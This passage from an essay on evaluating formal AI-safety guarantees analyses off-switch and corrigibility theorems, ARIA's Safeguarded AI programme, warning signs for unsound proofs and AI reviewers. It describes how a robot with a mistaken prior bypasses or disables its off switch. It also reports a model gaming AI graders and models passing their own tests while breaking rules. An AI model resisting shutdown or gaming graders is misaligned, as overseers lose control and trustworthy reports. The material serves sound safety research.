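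Hatfield-Dodds estimates that the proof would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Scientists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. For example, they recently found some in the gut that assembles itself into rectangles, and they have hardly any idea what it is for. The proof would also require quantum chemistry calculations far beyond anything possible today.

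The phrase also fails an earlier check, because nobody has defined "safe for humans". The same DNA may be harmless in a sealed tube and dangerous in a living microbe, so a definition would have to cover what people might later do with it. Tegmark and Omohundro compare their plan to drug regulation, in which a company must "prove" to officials that a drug is safe. Companies do this with clinical trials, which provide statistical evidence about the people who took part. The comparison supports requiring strong evidence before use, but it doesn't show that a mathematical proof is possible.

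A more modest version of the proposal is much easier to defend. Provable contracts can check digital signatures, so a machine could have this specification: *it makes a sequence only if an approved screening service has signed that exact sequence.* A machine could meet or fail this specification, and an unsigned sequence in its output tray would show that it had failed. Engineers could use existing methods to prove that the machine's software meets it. They would have to assume that nobody steals the signing key or rewires the machine, and that the screening service recognises dangerous sequences. All the difficult biology is in the last assumption, which experts would have to support with the usual kind of evidence.

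Labeling a machine sold today "provably safe for humans" would be *pseudo-rigorous*. A proof that the machine makes only signed sequences would be *sound but narrow*. It would still be useful because it would stop anyone from simply skipping the screening.

### The off-switch game

Some researchers have proved theorems about a smaller question, whether a machine would let people turn it off. A machine with almost any goal has a reason to resist, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that the machine's uncertainty about its goal can remove this reason.

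In the game, a robot wants whatever is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It has a plan and can act on it at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for the human to approve it or switch the robot off. Suppose the robot believes there is a 70% chance that the plan is worth 10 to the human and a 30% chance that it is worth −20. A rational human knows which is true and stops only a bad plan.

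| Robot's choice | Good plan (70%) | Bad plan (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −20 | 1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the human | 10 | 0 | 7 |

Waiting is best by 6 points. More generally, a rational human replaces every negative outcome with zero and leaves the positive ones unchanged, so waiting is never worse than acting or switching off. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

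If the human chooses wrongly with probability e, regardless of the stakes, waiting yields an average of 7 − 13e and remains the best choice until the human is wrong about 46% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic formula, in which mistakes are rarer when more is at stake. When the robot is nearly certain of its action's value, a lower rate of human error is enough to make waiting the worse choice. Their example is a self-driving car with a toddler as its only passenger, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

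The theorem assumes that the robot's prior, the probabilities it starts with, is correct. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) describes cases in which a programmer's error about the machine's possible goals removes its incentive to obey a shutdown command. Suppose the plan in the example above still has a 70% chance of being good, but a mistaken prior makes the robot 99% sure that it is. The robot now expects 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.7 from acting at once. If the human errs 3% of the time, it expects only about 9.6 from waiting, so it bypasses the switch. Under the true probabilities, acting is worth 1 on average and waiting is worth 6.6. If the prior had ruled out a bad plan entirely, any chance of human error would make the robot act.

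The off switch thus stops working when the designers have made a mistake, which is when people most need it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues partly anticipated this. They warned that an overconfident robot would be hard to correct, and left the problem of wrong models to future work. They also noted that if the robot can learn about the human's wishes in some other way, it may have a reason to disable the switch first and decide later.

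Later papers change the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers arbitrary beliefs and kinds of irrationality, and calls the specific formulas in the original paper typically unrealistic. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the human and the machine each see only part of the situation, and giving the human more information can make the machine less likely to wait.

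The original theorem is *sound but narrow*. It gives a real reason for a machine to accept shutdown, but that reason depends on a prior that nobody knows how to check for a complex system.

### A theorem about corrigibility

Researchers call an AI system corrigible if it accepts correction. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues listed five requirements: the system shuts down when asked, doesn't prevent people from pressing the off switch, doesn't try to get the switch pressed, builds only successors that also obey, and otherwise does its job. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) claims to give the first implementable framework for corrigibility with provable guarantees over many steps. Whether it is the first depends on what counts as "implementable", because Holtman had already proved in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) that a safety layer works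 in many "non-hostile universes", and had published a simulator.

Nayebi begins with a single round of the off-switch game in which the assistant can also send messages. It maximises α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅, where the α's are weights in decreasing order and the U's are five scores:

- U₁, for deference, is 1 if the assistant waits for the human, and −1 if it acts at once or switches itself off.
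- U₂, for access to the switch, is 0 minus any change in the expected chance that the off switch works.
- U₃, for truthfulness, is 1 if every message is true and −1 otherwise.
- U₄, for caution, is 0 minus the average change in a set of side measures, such as whether the power supply is intact. It is never below −1.
- U₅, for usefulness, is the value of the task, between −B and B.

According to the theorem, if the weights are far enough apart, the best policy always waits, preserves access to the switch, sends only true messages, avoids side effects and does the task as well as those requirements allow. Weights of 8, 5, 4, 3 and 1 satisfy the conditions when B is 1 and the constant for caution has its most favourable value. Waiting then gains 16 points over acting at once, because U₁ rises from −1 to 1. The assistant waits because the most it can lose on truthfulness, caution and usefulness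 by doing so is 8 + 3 + 2 = 13 points.

This conclusion is correct, and it follows almost directly from the definition of U₁, which rewards waiting. Rewarding waiting directly is an advantage over the original off-switch game, because the assistant waits even if its beliefs about the task are badly wrong, but the human has to approve everything. Nayebi proves that a corrigible assistant can still do more harm than good. The proof that this assistant benefits people assumes that the human always presses the switch when the available information favours it, which a tired or hurried person will not always do.

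Two of the other definitions rule out very little. For U₂, the paper counts the switch as working if waiting and then pressing it leads to a state in the "shutdown region". But it defines that region to include every state that results from waiting and then pressing the switch. If someone has cut the wire and the machine keeps running after the human presses the switch, the resulting state is still in the shutdown region, so the broken switch counts as working. U₂ is therefore always 0, whatever the assistant does. This is easy to fix, for example by defining the region as the states in which the processor has no power, but the condition on α₁ leaves out α₂, so someone would have to check the proof again. For U₃, an assistant that sends no messages gets the maximum score, because "every message is true" holds when there are none, but it gives the human nothing to base a decision on.

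The abstract's claim about assistants that learn the five scores from data and act over many rounds is stronger than the theorem behind it. According to the abstract, the probability of a safety failure stays bounded even if the assistant learns each score only to "mean-squared error ε". The theorem assumes that the *largest* error over all possible histories is small, a far more demanding condition. A score that is wrong by 2 on one history in a million has a mean-squared error of only 0.000004, but its largest error is 2, and an assistant that maximises the score may seek out that history.

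The theorem also requires the assistant to discount future points heavily. Its discount factor, γ, is how much a point in the next round counts compared with a point now. The smallest safety margin must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights. For the weights above, with B equal to 1, the margin is 1 and the sum is 21, so γ must be below 1/43. For any choice of weights, γ must be below 1/9, because the smallest margin is always less than α₄ and the four largest weights always add up to more than 4α₄. Designers of systems that plan ahead normally use values close to 1. Nayebi suggests increasing the gaps between the weights as γ approaches 1, but larger gaps also increase the sum, so γ must still be below 1/9.

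With γ below 1/9, the bound on the probability of failure grows by a factor of more than nine with each extra round. Over ten rounds, the bound multiplies the errors by more than 400 million. If the total error is only a hundred-millionth of the smallest margin, the bound is more than 4, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

Under the final part of the theorem, people benefit overall if g, the task's expected value while the assistant behaves safely, is at least B. But B is the most the task can ever be worth, so g would have to equal B in every situation. The permitted error is then zero, so this part never applies to an assistant that has learned its scores imperfectly.

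Successors obey because the paper defines the command that creates them to pass on the same five scores. Nayebi acknowledges that attackers could overwrite the scores, and proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever misbehave. Like other results about all possible programs, this doesn't prevent people from verifying a particular program that they designed to be verifiable.

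The result on deference in a single round is *sound but narrow*. The main claim, about learned assistants over many rounds, is *mistaken* because the theorem assumes much more than the abstract states. The paper gives all its definitions and constants, so a reader can find these faults with school algebra, and others can try to repair them.

### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put guaranteed safe AI into practice is a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. It began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. According to Ammann, who now directs it, the original aim was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. It also aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verified gatekeeper. One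 group of teams would create the mathematical languages and software, another would receive £18 million to develop the machine learning, and a third would apply the results to problems such as balancing an electricity grid.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. Ordinary AI models would probably soon have many of the abilities that a dedicated team was supposed to develop, which made the team seem less valuable. The £18 million went to the mathematical tools.

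A second change came in 2026, when ARIA dropped a planned round of funding for physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, though existing projects could finish. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that rapid progress had refuted the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. It aims to let AI agents produce verified software much faster and on a larger scale than people can.

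The results so far are mostly foundational. Some of the theory projects had finished by September 2026 and others were still running. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes their intended output as a single, dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and proofs. A team working on medicine supply chains has interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of the processes they described. ARIA plans to announce the winners of its first cybersecurity call in the coming months and is accepting proposals for a second on a rolling basis. ARIA does not appear to have announced a formal guarantee for an AI system that controls anything physical.

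The new call is well designed by the standards of the earlier checks. Teams must build software for real use, prove its main security properties by machine, and state their assumptions and the attackers they aim to defend against. A separate team will then try to break each system. Such guarantees could be *sound and useful* to whoever runs the software. They would be *sound but narrow* as an answer to the programme's original question of whether people can safely let frontier AI run a power grid.

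## How much weight each warning sign deserves

Some faults, such as contradictory assumptions in a theorem, are enough on their own to reject a guarantee. Other signs, such as a grand tone or an unknown author, only make soundness less likely, and a reviewer who treats them as proof will reject some good work.

### Defects that defeat a guarantee

A decisive defect is one that no sound guarantee can have. Three of them explain many of the failures described so far.

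| Defect | How the reviewer demonstrates it | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| A key term has no definition | Two readings of the term, one that makes the claim true and one that makes it false | Nothing definite, until the author supplies a definition |
| The assumptions contradict each other | A derivation of 0 = 1 from them | A true theorem about no system at all |
| The theorem is not the headline claim | A system that satisfies the theorem and breaks the headline claim | The theorem, as a narrower guarantee |

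Reviewers make mistakes too, so demonstrating a flaw matters as much as identifying it. An author can dismiss "the definition is unclear" as an opinion, but can check a derivation of 0 = 1 in a few minutes.

Shashank (2026), in *FCP*, describes software built on this principle. It covers eight situations in which a proof can wrongly certify a requirement, and looks for a concrete example of each that a person can inspect. Software can settle all of them except the one where the formula's meaning differs from the requirement's. In that situation, the tool can only find a case where two readings differ and ask a person which is right.

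The software examined an AI agent that handled returns for an online store. A simple version of the agent passed every action its language model proposed straight to the store's tools, so the store's rules held only when the model followed them. The software demonstrated this with a $406 refund in the first turn of a conversation. Another version, with 91 lines of guard code, enforced eight of the nine checkable rules whatever the model proposed. It broke the ninth because the store's instructions contradicted each other.

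A decisive defect invalidates the guarantee as written, but the system may still be safe, and the author may be able to repair the theorem. Adding one name to a message was enough to fix the Needham-Schroeder protocol.

### Working out the odds

Signs that are not decisive still carry information, and a little arithmetic shows how much. Suppose that 1 claim in 50 is sound, and that some sign, such as a promise to revolutionise the field, appears in 80% of unsound claims and 10% of sound ones. These figures are illustrative, and the real ones would vary from field to field. Out of 10,000 claims, the reviewer would see:

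| | Sound | Unsound | Chance that such a claim is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign present | 20 | 7,840 | About 1 in 400 |
| Sign absent | 180 | 1,960 | About 1 in 12 |
| All claims | 200 | 9,800 | 1 in 50 |

The sign is a good guide to what to read first. If a full review takes 20 hours, a reviewer spends about 240 hours to find each sound claim among those without the sign, and almost 7,900 hours to find each one among those with it. But a reviewer who never reads the claims with the sign will miss 20 of the 200 sound claims.

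The result also depends on where the claims come from. At a specialist conference where half the submissions are sound, a paper with the same warning sign would still have a 1 in 9 chance of being sound, which is far too high to justify dismissing it.

Checking for several warning signs may add little if the signs usually occur together. If three signs have these frequencies and occur independently, a claim with none of them has about a 65% chance of being sound. If the three always appear together, the absence of all three is no more informative than the absence of one, and the chance is still 1 in 12. Tone, layout and citations usually go together because people learn them in the same graduate programmes, so checking ten points of style may show only that the author went to university.

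Quick checks for decisive defects are much better than this, but passing them isn't enough either. Suppose an hour spent on the definitions, the assumptions and the headline claim exposes 90% of unsound claims and never rejects a sound one. That leaves 980 of the 9,800 unsound claims and all 200 sound ones, so a claim that passes has about a 1 in 6 chance of being sound. To raise that chance to about even, the check would have to expose 98% of the unsound claims. The unsound claims that pass have faults in the proof, the constants or the unproved code, which the slower checks cover. The encryption method OCB2 would have passed any one-hour check during the 14 years before researchers found the error in its proof.

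### Two lists of warning signs

Probably the best-known list of warning signs is *The Crackpot Index* (Baez, 1998), which is partly a joke. It rates "potentially revolutionary contributions to physics" by adding points to a starting credit of −5. A vacuous statement adds 2 points, an inconsistent one 3, and a new term without a proper definition 10. Comparing oneself to Galileo adds 40, and claiming a revolutionary theory but making no concrete testable predictions adds 50.

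For formal guarantees, Baez's point values are nearly the reverse of what they should be. A paper whose only fault is one contradiction among its assumptions would score −2, although its theorem is worthless. A sound paper that opens by saying that its author worked on the problem alone for ten years would score 15. The logician Greg Restall (2003), in *A Crackpot Index*, was pleased that Baez gives so few points for outright inconsistency. The values make more sense for physics, their original purpose, because one inconsistent remark need not ruin a long physics paper. The item with the most points, for a theory with no testable predictions, also suits formal guarantees, because a definition that rules nothing out has the same fault.

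*The PrimePages' Crackpot index*, Caldwell's adaptation of the list for a mailing list about prime numbers, subtracts 5 points for each refereed publication in a closely related area. In *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong* (January 2008), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked how to decide within ten minutes whether a claimed solution to a famous problem is worth reading. He granted that people pay more attention to well-known names, but he saw a danger of elitism, so he ignored the author's record and considered only what a reader can infer from the text.

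His ten signs are a mixture of decisive defects and matters of style. The right-hand column is a reviewer's classification, not his.

| Sign | Weight |
|---|---|
| 1. The authors don't use TeX, the standard typesetting system for mathematics | Shifts the odds |
| 2. They misunderstand the question | Decisive, if the reviewer can show it |
| 3. The approach would also prove something stronger, and maybe false | Decisive, if the stronger result is false |
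| 4. It conflicts with a known impossibility result | Decisive, if that result applies |
| 5. "We show" in the abstract becomes "seems to work" by the end | Decisive against the headline claim |
| 6. The paper has technical detail but no new idea | Shifts the odds |
| 7. It doesn't build on earlier work | Shifts the odds |
| 8. It spends a lot of space on standard material | Shifts the odds |
| 9. It dwells on practical or philosophical consequences | Shifts the odds |
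| 10. The techniques seem too weak for the problem | Shifts the odds |

His example of the third sign comes from logic puzzles. In 3SAT, a computer has to decide whether a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C" can all be true together. In 2SAT, each condition has only two parts, and fast methods can solve it. A proof that 3SAT is hard must therefore be wrong if it works just as well for 2SAT. One commenter told an author that his proof had this fault. The author replied that his lemma was false for 2SAT, because 2SAT has a fast algorithm. This reply doesn't answer the objection, because an argument that also "proves" the false lemma for 2SAT can't be trusted for 3SAT.

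Aaronson calls the tenth sign the decisive one in many cases. He compares it to a friend who blindfolds you, drives you around Boston for twenty minutes, and then says you are in Beijing. You can't disprove it on the spot, but you are more likely to be in Chinatown. The tenth sign is also the hardest to apply, because people disagree about which techniques count as weak. A commenter argued that the 2002 paper with a fast, exact test for prime numbers showed signs 6, 7 and 10. Aaronson disagreed, because he saw a big new idea in it and a good reason why nobody had tried it before.

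He acknowledges that a paper can show some of the signs, particularly the last five, and still be right, or show none and still be wrong. He estimates that the first sign, not using TeX, catches at least 60% of wrong breakthroughs by itself, but two pioneers of quantum computing, David Deutsch and Lov Grover, didn't use TeX either. A paper claiming a fast method for deciding whether two networks have the same structure prompted the list. Three of his readers had written to say it looked good, but it turned out to have a serious flaw.

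Two years later Vinay Deolalikar announced a proof that P ≠ NP, which means roughly that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check. The follow-up list *Eight Signs A Claimed P≠NP Proof Is Wrong* (2010) gives most of the credit to the researchers who studied the paper and worked out within days why it failed. One reason, related to the third sign, was that the structure of the set of solutions, on which Deolalikar relied, cannot by itself separate hard problems from much easier ones. *Quick tests for checking whether a new math result is plausible*, prompted by this proof and a failed 2011 proof of the Collatz conjecture, presents such tests as an initial screen, and they can be little more than that.

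### Sound work that looked wrong

In 1984 Louis de Branges of Purdue University announced a proof of the 68-year-old Bieberbach conjecture. The conjecture concerns functions f(z) = z + a₂z² + a₃z³ + … that never send two points of a disc of radius 1 to the same place, and it limits the size of each aₙ to n. Mathematicians had proved this only for n up to 6. De Branges had announced proofs before that turned out to be wrong, his manuscript was hundreds of pages long, and its main tools were decades old. Few colleagues in America wanted to read it. He then travelled to Leningrad, where a seminar of specialists worked through the argument with him, confirmed it and helped shorten it.

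The same author later announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts did not accept. His record was therefore a reasonable guide to the odds that one of his proofs was correct, but anyone who judged his best result by it would have been wrong.

Kurt Heegner's case is worse, because the experts thought they had found a decisive defect in his proof. In 1952 Heegner, a radio engineer and private scholar in Berlin, published a solution to a problem of Gauss about number systems with unique factorisation. In the ordinary whole numbers, 6 factors only as 2 × 3, but if √−5 is added, 6 is also (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). Gauss had found nine systems that include the square root of a negative number and still have unique factorisation, the last of them involving √−163, and he suspected that there were no others. Heegner proved that he was right, but the paper was hard to follow, and readers believed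 that it depended on an unproved statement in an old textbook. Heegner died in 1965. Alan Baker and Harold Stark published accepted proofs soon afterwards, and Stark then went back to Heegner's paper and found that the gap was small and easy to fill.

Nobody had shown Heegner a step that failed. Demanding such a demonstration is useful in practice because a reviewer who had tried to derive a false consequence from the suspected gap would not have found one, and might have begun to doubt that the gap was real.

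A good reputation doesn't guarantee that a paper is correct either. In *More Wrong Things I Said in Papers*, Aaronson recalls an earlier post in which he admitted to four substantive mathematical errors that his students and colleagues had found in his published papers. None affected the papers' main messages, but his reputation would not have protected a reader who relied on one of the faulty details.

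### Why lists lose their value

Once a list of warning signs is public, authors can write papers that avoid them, and AI systems can do so without being asked. A chatbot produces TeX by default, adds a section on earlier work and will tone down comparisons to Galileo, but none of this changes the theorem.

In the earlier example, suppose rewriting by AI reduces the sign's frequency among unsound claims from 80% to 12%, while 10% of sound claims still have it. A claim with the sign now has about a 1 in 60 chance of being sound, and a claim without it about 1 in 49. Both are close to the original 1 in 50, so the sign is almost useless. It may even become harmful if the people who still write in an eccentric style are mostly those who didn't use a chatbot. Moderators of forums that screen for AI-written text know that this screening doesn't test whether claims are sound.

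If the reviewer is also an AI model, the author's model can tailor its argument directly to the reviewer's preferences. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression of one model, but training a system on graders' scores rewards this behavior.

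Checks for decisive defects are harder to game, because the easiest way to pass them is often to repair the guarantee. An author who has to supply some examples that meet a definition and some that don't will have mostly worked out a real definition. Some authors will still use a circular definition, so a person has to look at the examples.

### AI models as reviewers

Reviewing is slow, and AI models are fast and cheap, so it matters how good their judgement is. In August 2026, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) measured one part of it by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps only the 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers felt strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two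 points.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. The lowest-scoring model agreed on about 41%. Baig and colleagues found that only Fable 5 scored above chance, and only narrowly. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the strongest models at the time on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so the results are weak evidence about which model judges best.

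The researchers and Fable 5 may both be better than these figures suggest. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 had used very little text to think in and no web search. A larger benchmark would also reduce the margin. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 machine learning proposals with the soundness scores that conference reviewers gave to the underlying papers, and a sample of that size would bring the margin down to about three points.

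Models do much better when they can learn from the results of their decisions. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts open-ended research problems and let them design one experiment after another, using each result to correct the next decision, while a separate AI agent wrote the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best human attempt to reach the same score, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The margin of error is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times as efficient. In TASTE, by contrast, the model gives a verdict and never learns how the research turned out.

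Neither benchmark tests proof checking, but the difference between them suggests asking a model reviewer to find an obviously unsafe system that satisfies the definition, because a person or a program can test the answer. Asking whether the guarantee is sound would instead pose the kind of question found in TASTE.

Asking several models for a verdict and counting votes is less helpful than it looks, because they make the same mistakes. Shashank gave three Claude models ten programming tasks, each with a hidden conflict between two rules. In one, a function had to hide the digits of a card number, showing the last four but never more than a quarter of the total. These rules clash for a 12-digit card, because a quarter of the total is only three digits. In nine of the ten tasks, all three models resolved the conflict in the same way, and in eight of those their programs gave identical answers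 in every case tried. Every program passed the tests written by the model that produced it, and every program broke a rule. The models mentioned the conflict in 25 of their 30 summaries, so someone who read the summaries would usually have known about it.

Judging went no better than writing. Three models each wrote an email in response to ten instructions that, read literally, no email could satisfy, because they required a greeting, three sentences about features and three about benefits in fewer than seven sentences. Claude Opus, acting as judge, passed all three emails on every point. It didn't count the greeting as a sentence, which is defensible, but it left that choice out of its evaluation.

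When two models separately translated the requirements for four chip designs into formulas, they disagreed 45 times, and every disagreement revealed a real error in at least one translation. They agreed 11 times, and were wrong in two of those. A reviewer should therefore investigate any disagreement between models and treat agreement as weak evidence that a translation is correct. These models all came from one company. Models from different companies may share fewer errors, though Shashank cites evidence that errors are correlated across language models in general. Withholding the original requirement from one model, as claimcheck does, removes one source of shared error.

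### A review of the Anthropic and Theorem proofs

On 22 October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after patching bugs it found. For one, a library for RISC-V chips, the property is that single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

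Suppose an engineer wants to use this library in a device that receives messages over a network. The device's program is single-threaded, meaning it does one thing at a time. The times below are rough estimates.

1. *The announced claim (10 minutes).* The stated property covers test programs, memory errors and inputs of limited size. "This library is secure" would go further on all three points. The engineer's own program may call the library's functions in an order that no test program uses, and a library free of memory errors can still return a wrong answer or reveal a secret. The engineer writes down the narrower sentence and reviews that.
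2. *The definitions (10 minutes).* A program that reads the eleventh byte of a ten-byte message has a memory error, one that checks the length first does not, and standard tools can detect the difference. The bugs that Claude had to patch suggest that properties of this kind exclude some real code. The engineer still confirms that an ordinary message gets as far as the library's main functions, because a test program that rejected every message would satisfy the property without showing anything.
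3. *The assumptions (15 minutes).* The device has a single thread, so that condition holds. On a server with several threads it would be false, and the review would end here. An attacker can send a message above the size limit, so the engineer adds a line of code that rejects long messages, which turns an assumption into something the device checks.
4. *The numbers (5 minutes).* The one that matters is the size limit. If it were 1,000 bytes and the device needed only 200, it would do no harm. If the device had to accept 5,000, a fault that appears only in long messages could escape the proof. The figure of 123 libraries is impressive but plays no part in the guarantee for any one of them.
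5. *New terms (1 minute).* There are none, since "memory error" and "single-threaded" have standard meanings.
6. *The proof (half a day, mostly computer time).* The engineer runs the proof through its checker and searches the files for commands that switch checking off. Then they delete one length test from a copy of the library and confirm that the proof fails.
7. *The verification boundary (2 hours).* The engineer compares the version on the device with the version in the proof. This needs care in a project that patched some libraries first, because an older release may still contain the bugs. The compiler, the processor and the rest of the device's program remain trusted. If that program uses the library in a way that the test programs don't, the engineer needs a new test program and a new proof.

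If the last two checks succeed, the guarantee is *sound and useful* for this device, and establishing that takes about a day. For the server with several threads, it is *sound but narrow*, which its owner would know after 35 minutes. Either way, the property is much weaker than the functional correctness of seL4, and any comparison of the effort behind the two should allow for that.

### A review of an invented alignment theorem

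The paper in this review, "A Machine-Checked Guarantee That a Learning Assistant Stays Aligned", is invented. The author uses TeX, cites the relevant literature, admits some limitations and supplies a Lean proof with only the standard axioms. The paper shows none of the stylistic warning signs in Aaronson's list.

The theorem is about a medical assistant that learns from its users' corrections. Let dₜ be the largest change that correction number t makes to the probability of any answer. The theorem has two conditions, which hold for every t = 1, 2, 3 and so on:

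- The assistant is responsive: dₜ ≥ 0.01.
- The assistant is stable: d₁ + d₂ + … + dₜ ≤ 0.05.

The conclusion is that, after any number of corrections, a panel of three doctors would judge at most 10 of its answers to a fixed list of 10,000 questions to be harmful.

The reviewer spends 10 minutes on the announced claim. The model was announced as "aligned", but the result covers only how rarely it is harmful on one list of medical questions. The reviewer notes this specification gap and moves on, because the narrower result might still be useful to a hospital.

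The reviewer spends five minutes checking the definitions. The definition of "harmful" passes, because the doctors can judge the answers without consulting the theorem. The reviewer then looks for an assistant that meets both the responsiveness and stability conditions, and finds that none can. After six corrections, responsiveness requires the sum of the changes to be at least 0.06, while stability requires it to be at most 0.05.

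The reviewer stops the review there, after 15 minutes, and spends another 20 on a short Lean proof that the two conditions imply 0 = 1, so that the author can check the contradiction. The same conditions imply that all 10,000 answers are harmful. The verdict is *mistaken* rather than *pseudo-rigorous*, because the paper defines its terms and makes a definite claim about learning assistants, but its theorem doesn't support that claim.

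A reviewer who started with the proof could have spent a day on it and found nothing wrong. The theorem is true, so the code compiles, the list of axioms is clean and a second kernel accepts the proof. Three AI models asked for a general verdict might well have praised it. Each condition looks sensible on its own, because people want an assistant that listens and doesn't drift.

The author could remove the contradiction by requiring responsiveness only for the first five corrections. The reviewer would then have to recheck the proof, which may have depended on the contradiction. The reviewer would also have to repeat the first check, because five changes of at least 0.01 use up the whole allowance of 0.05, so the "learning assistant" in the title would ignore every correction after the fifth.
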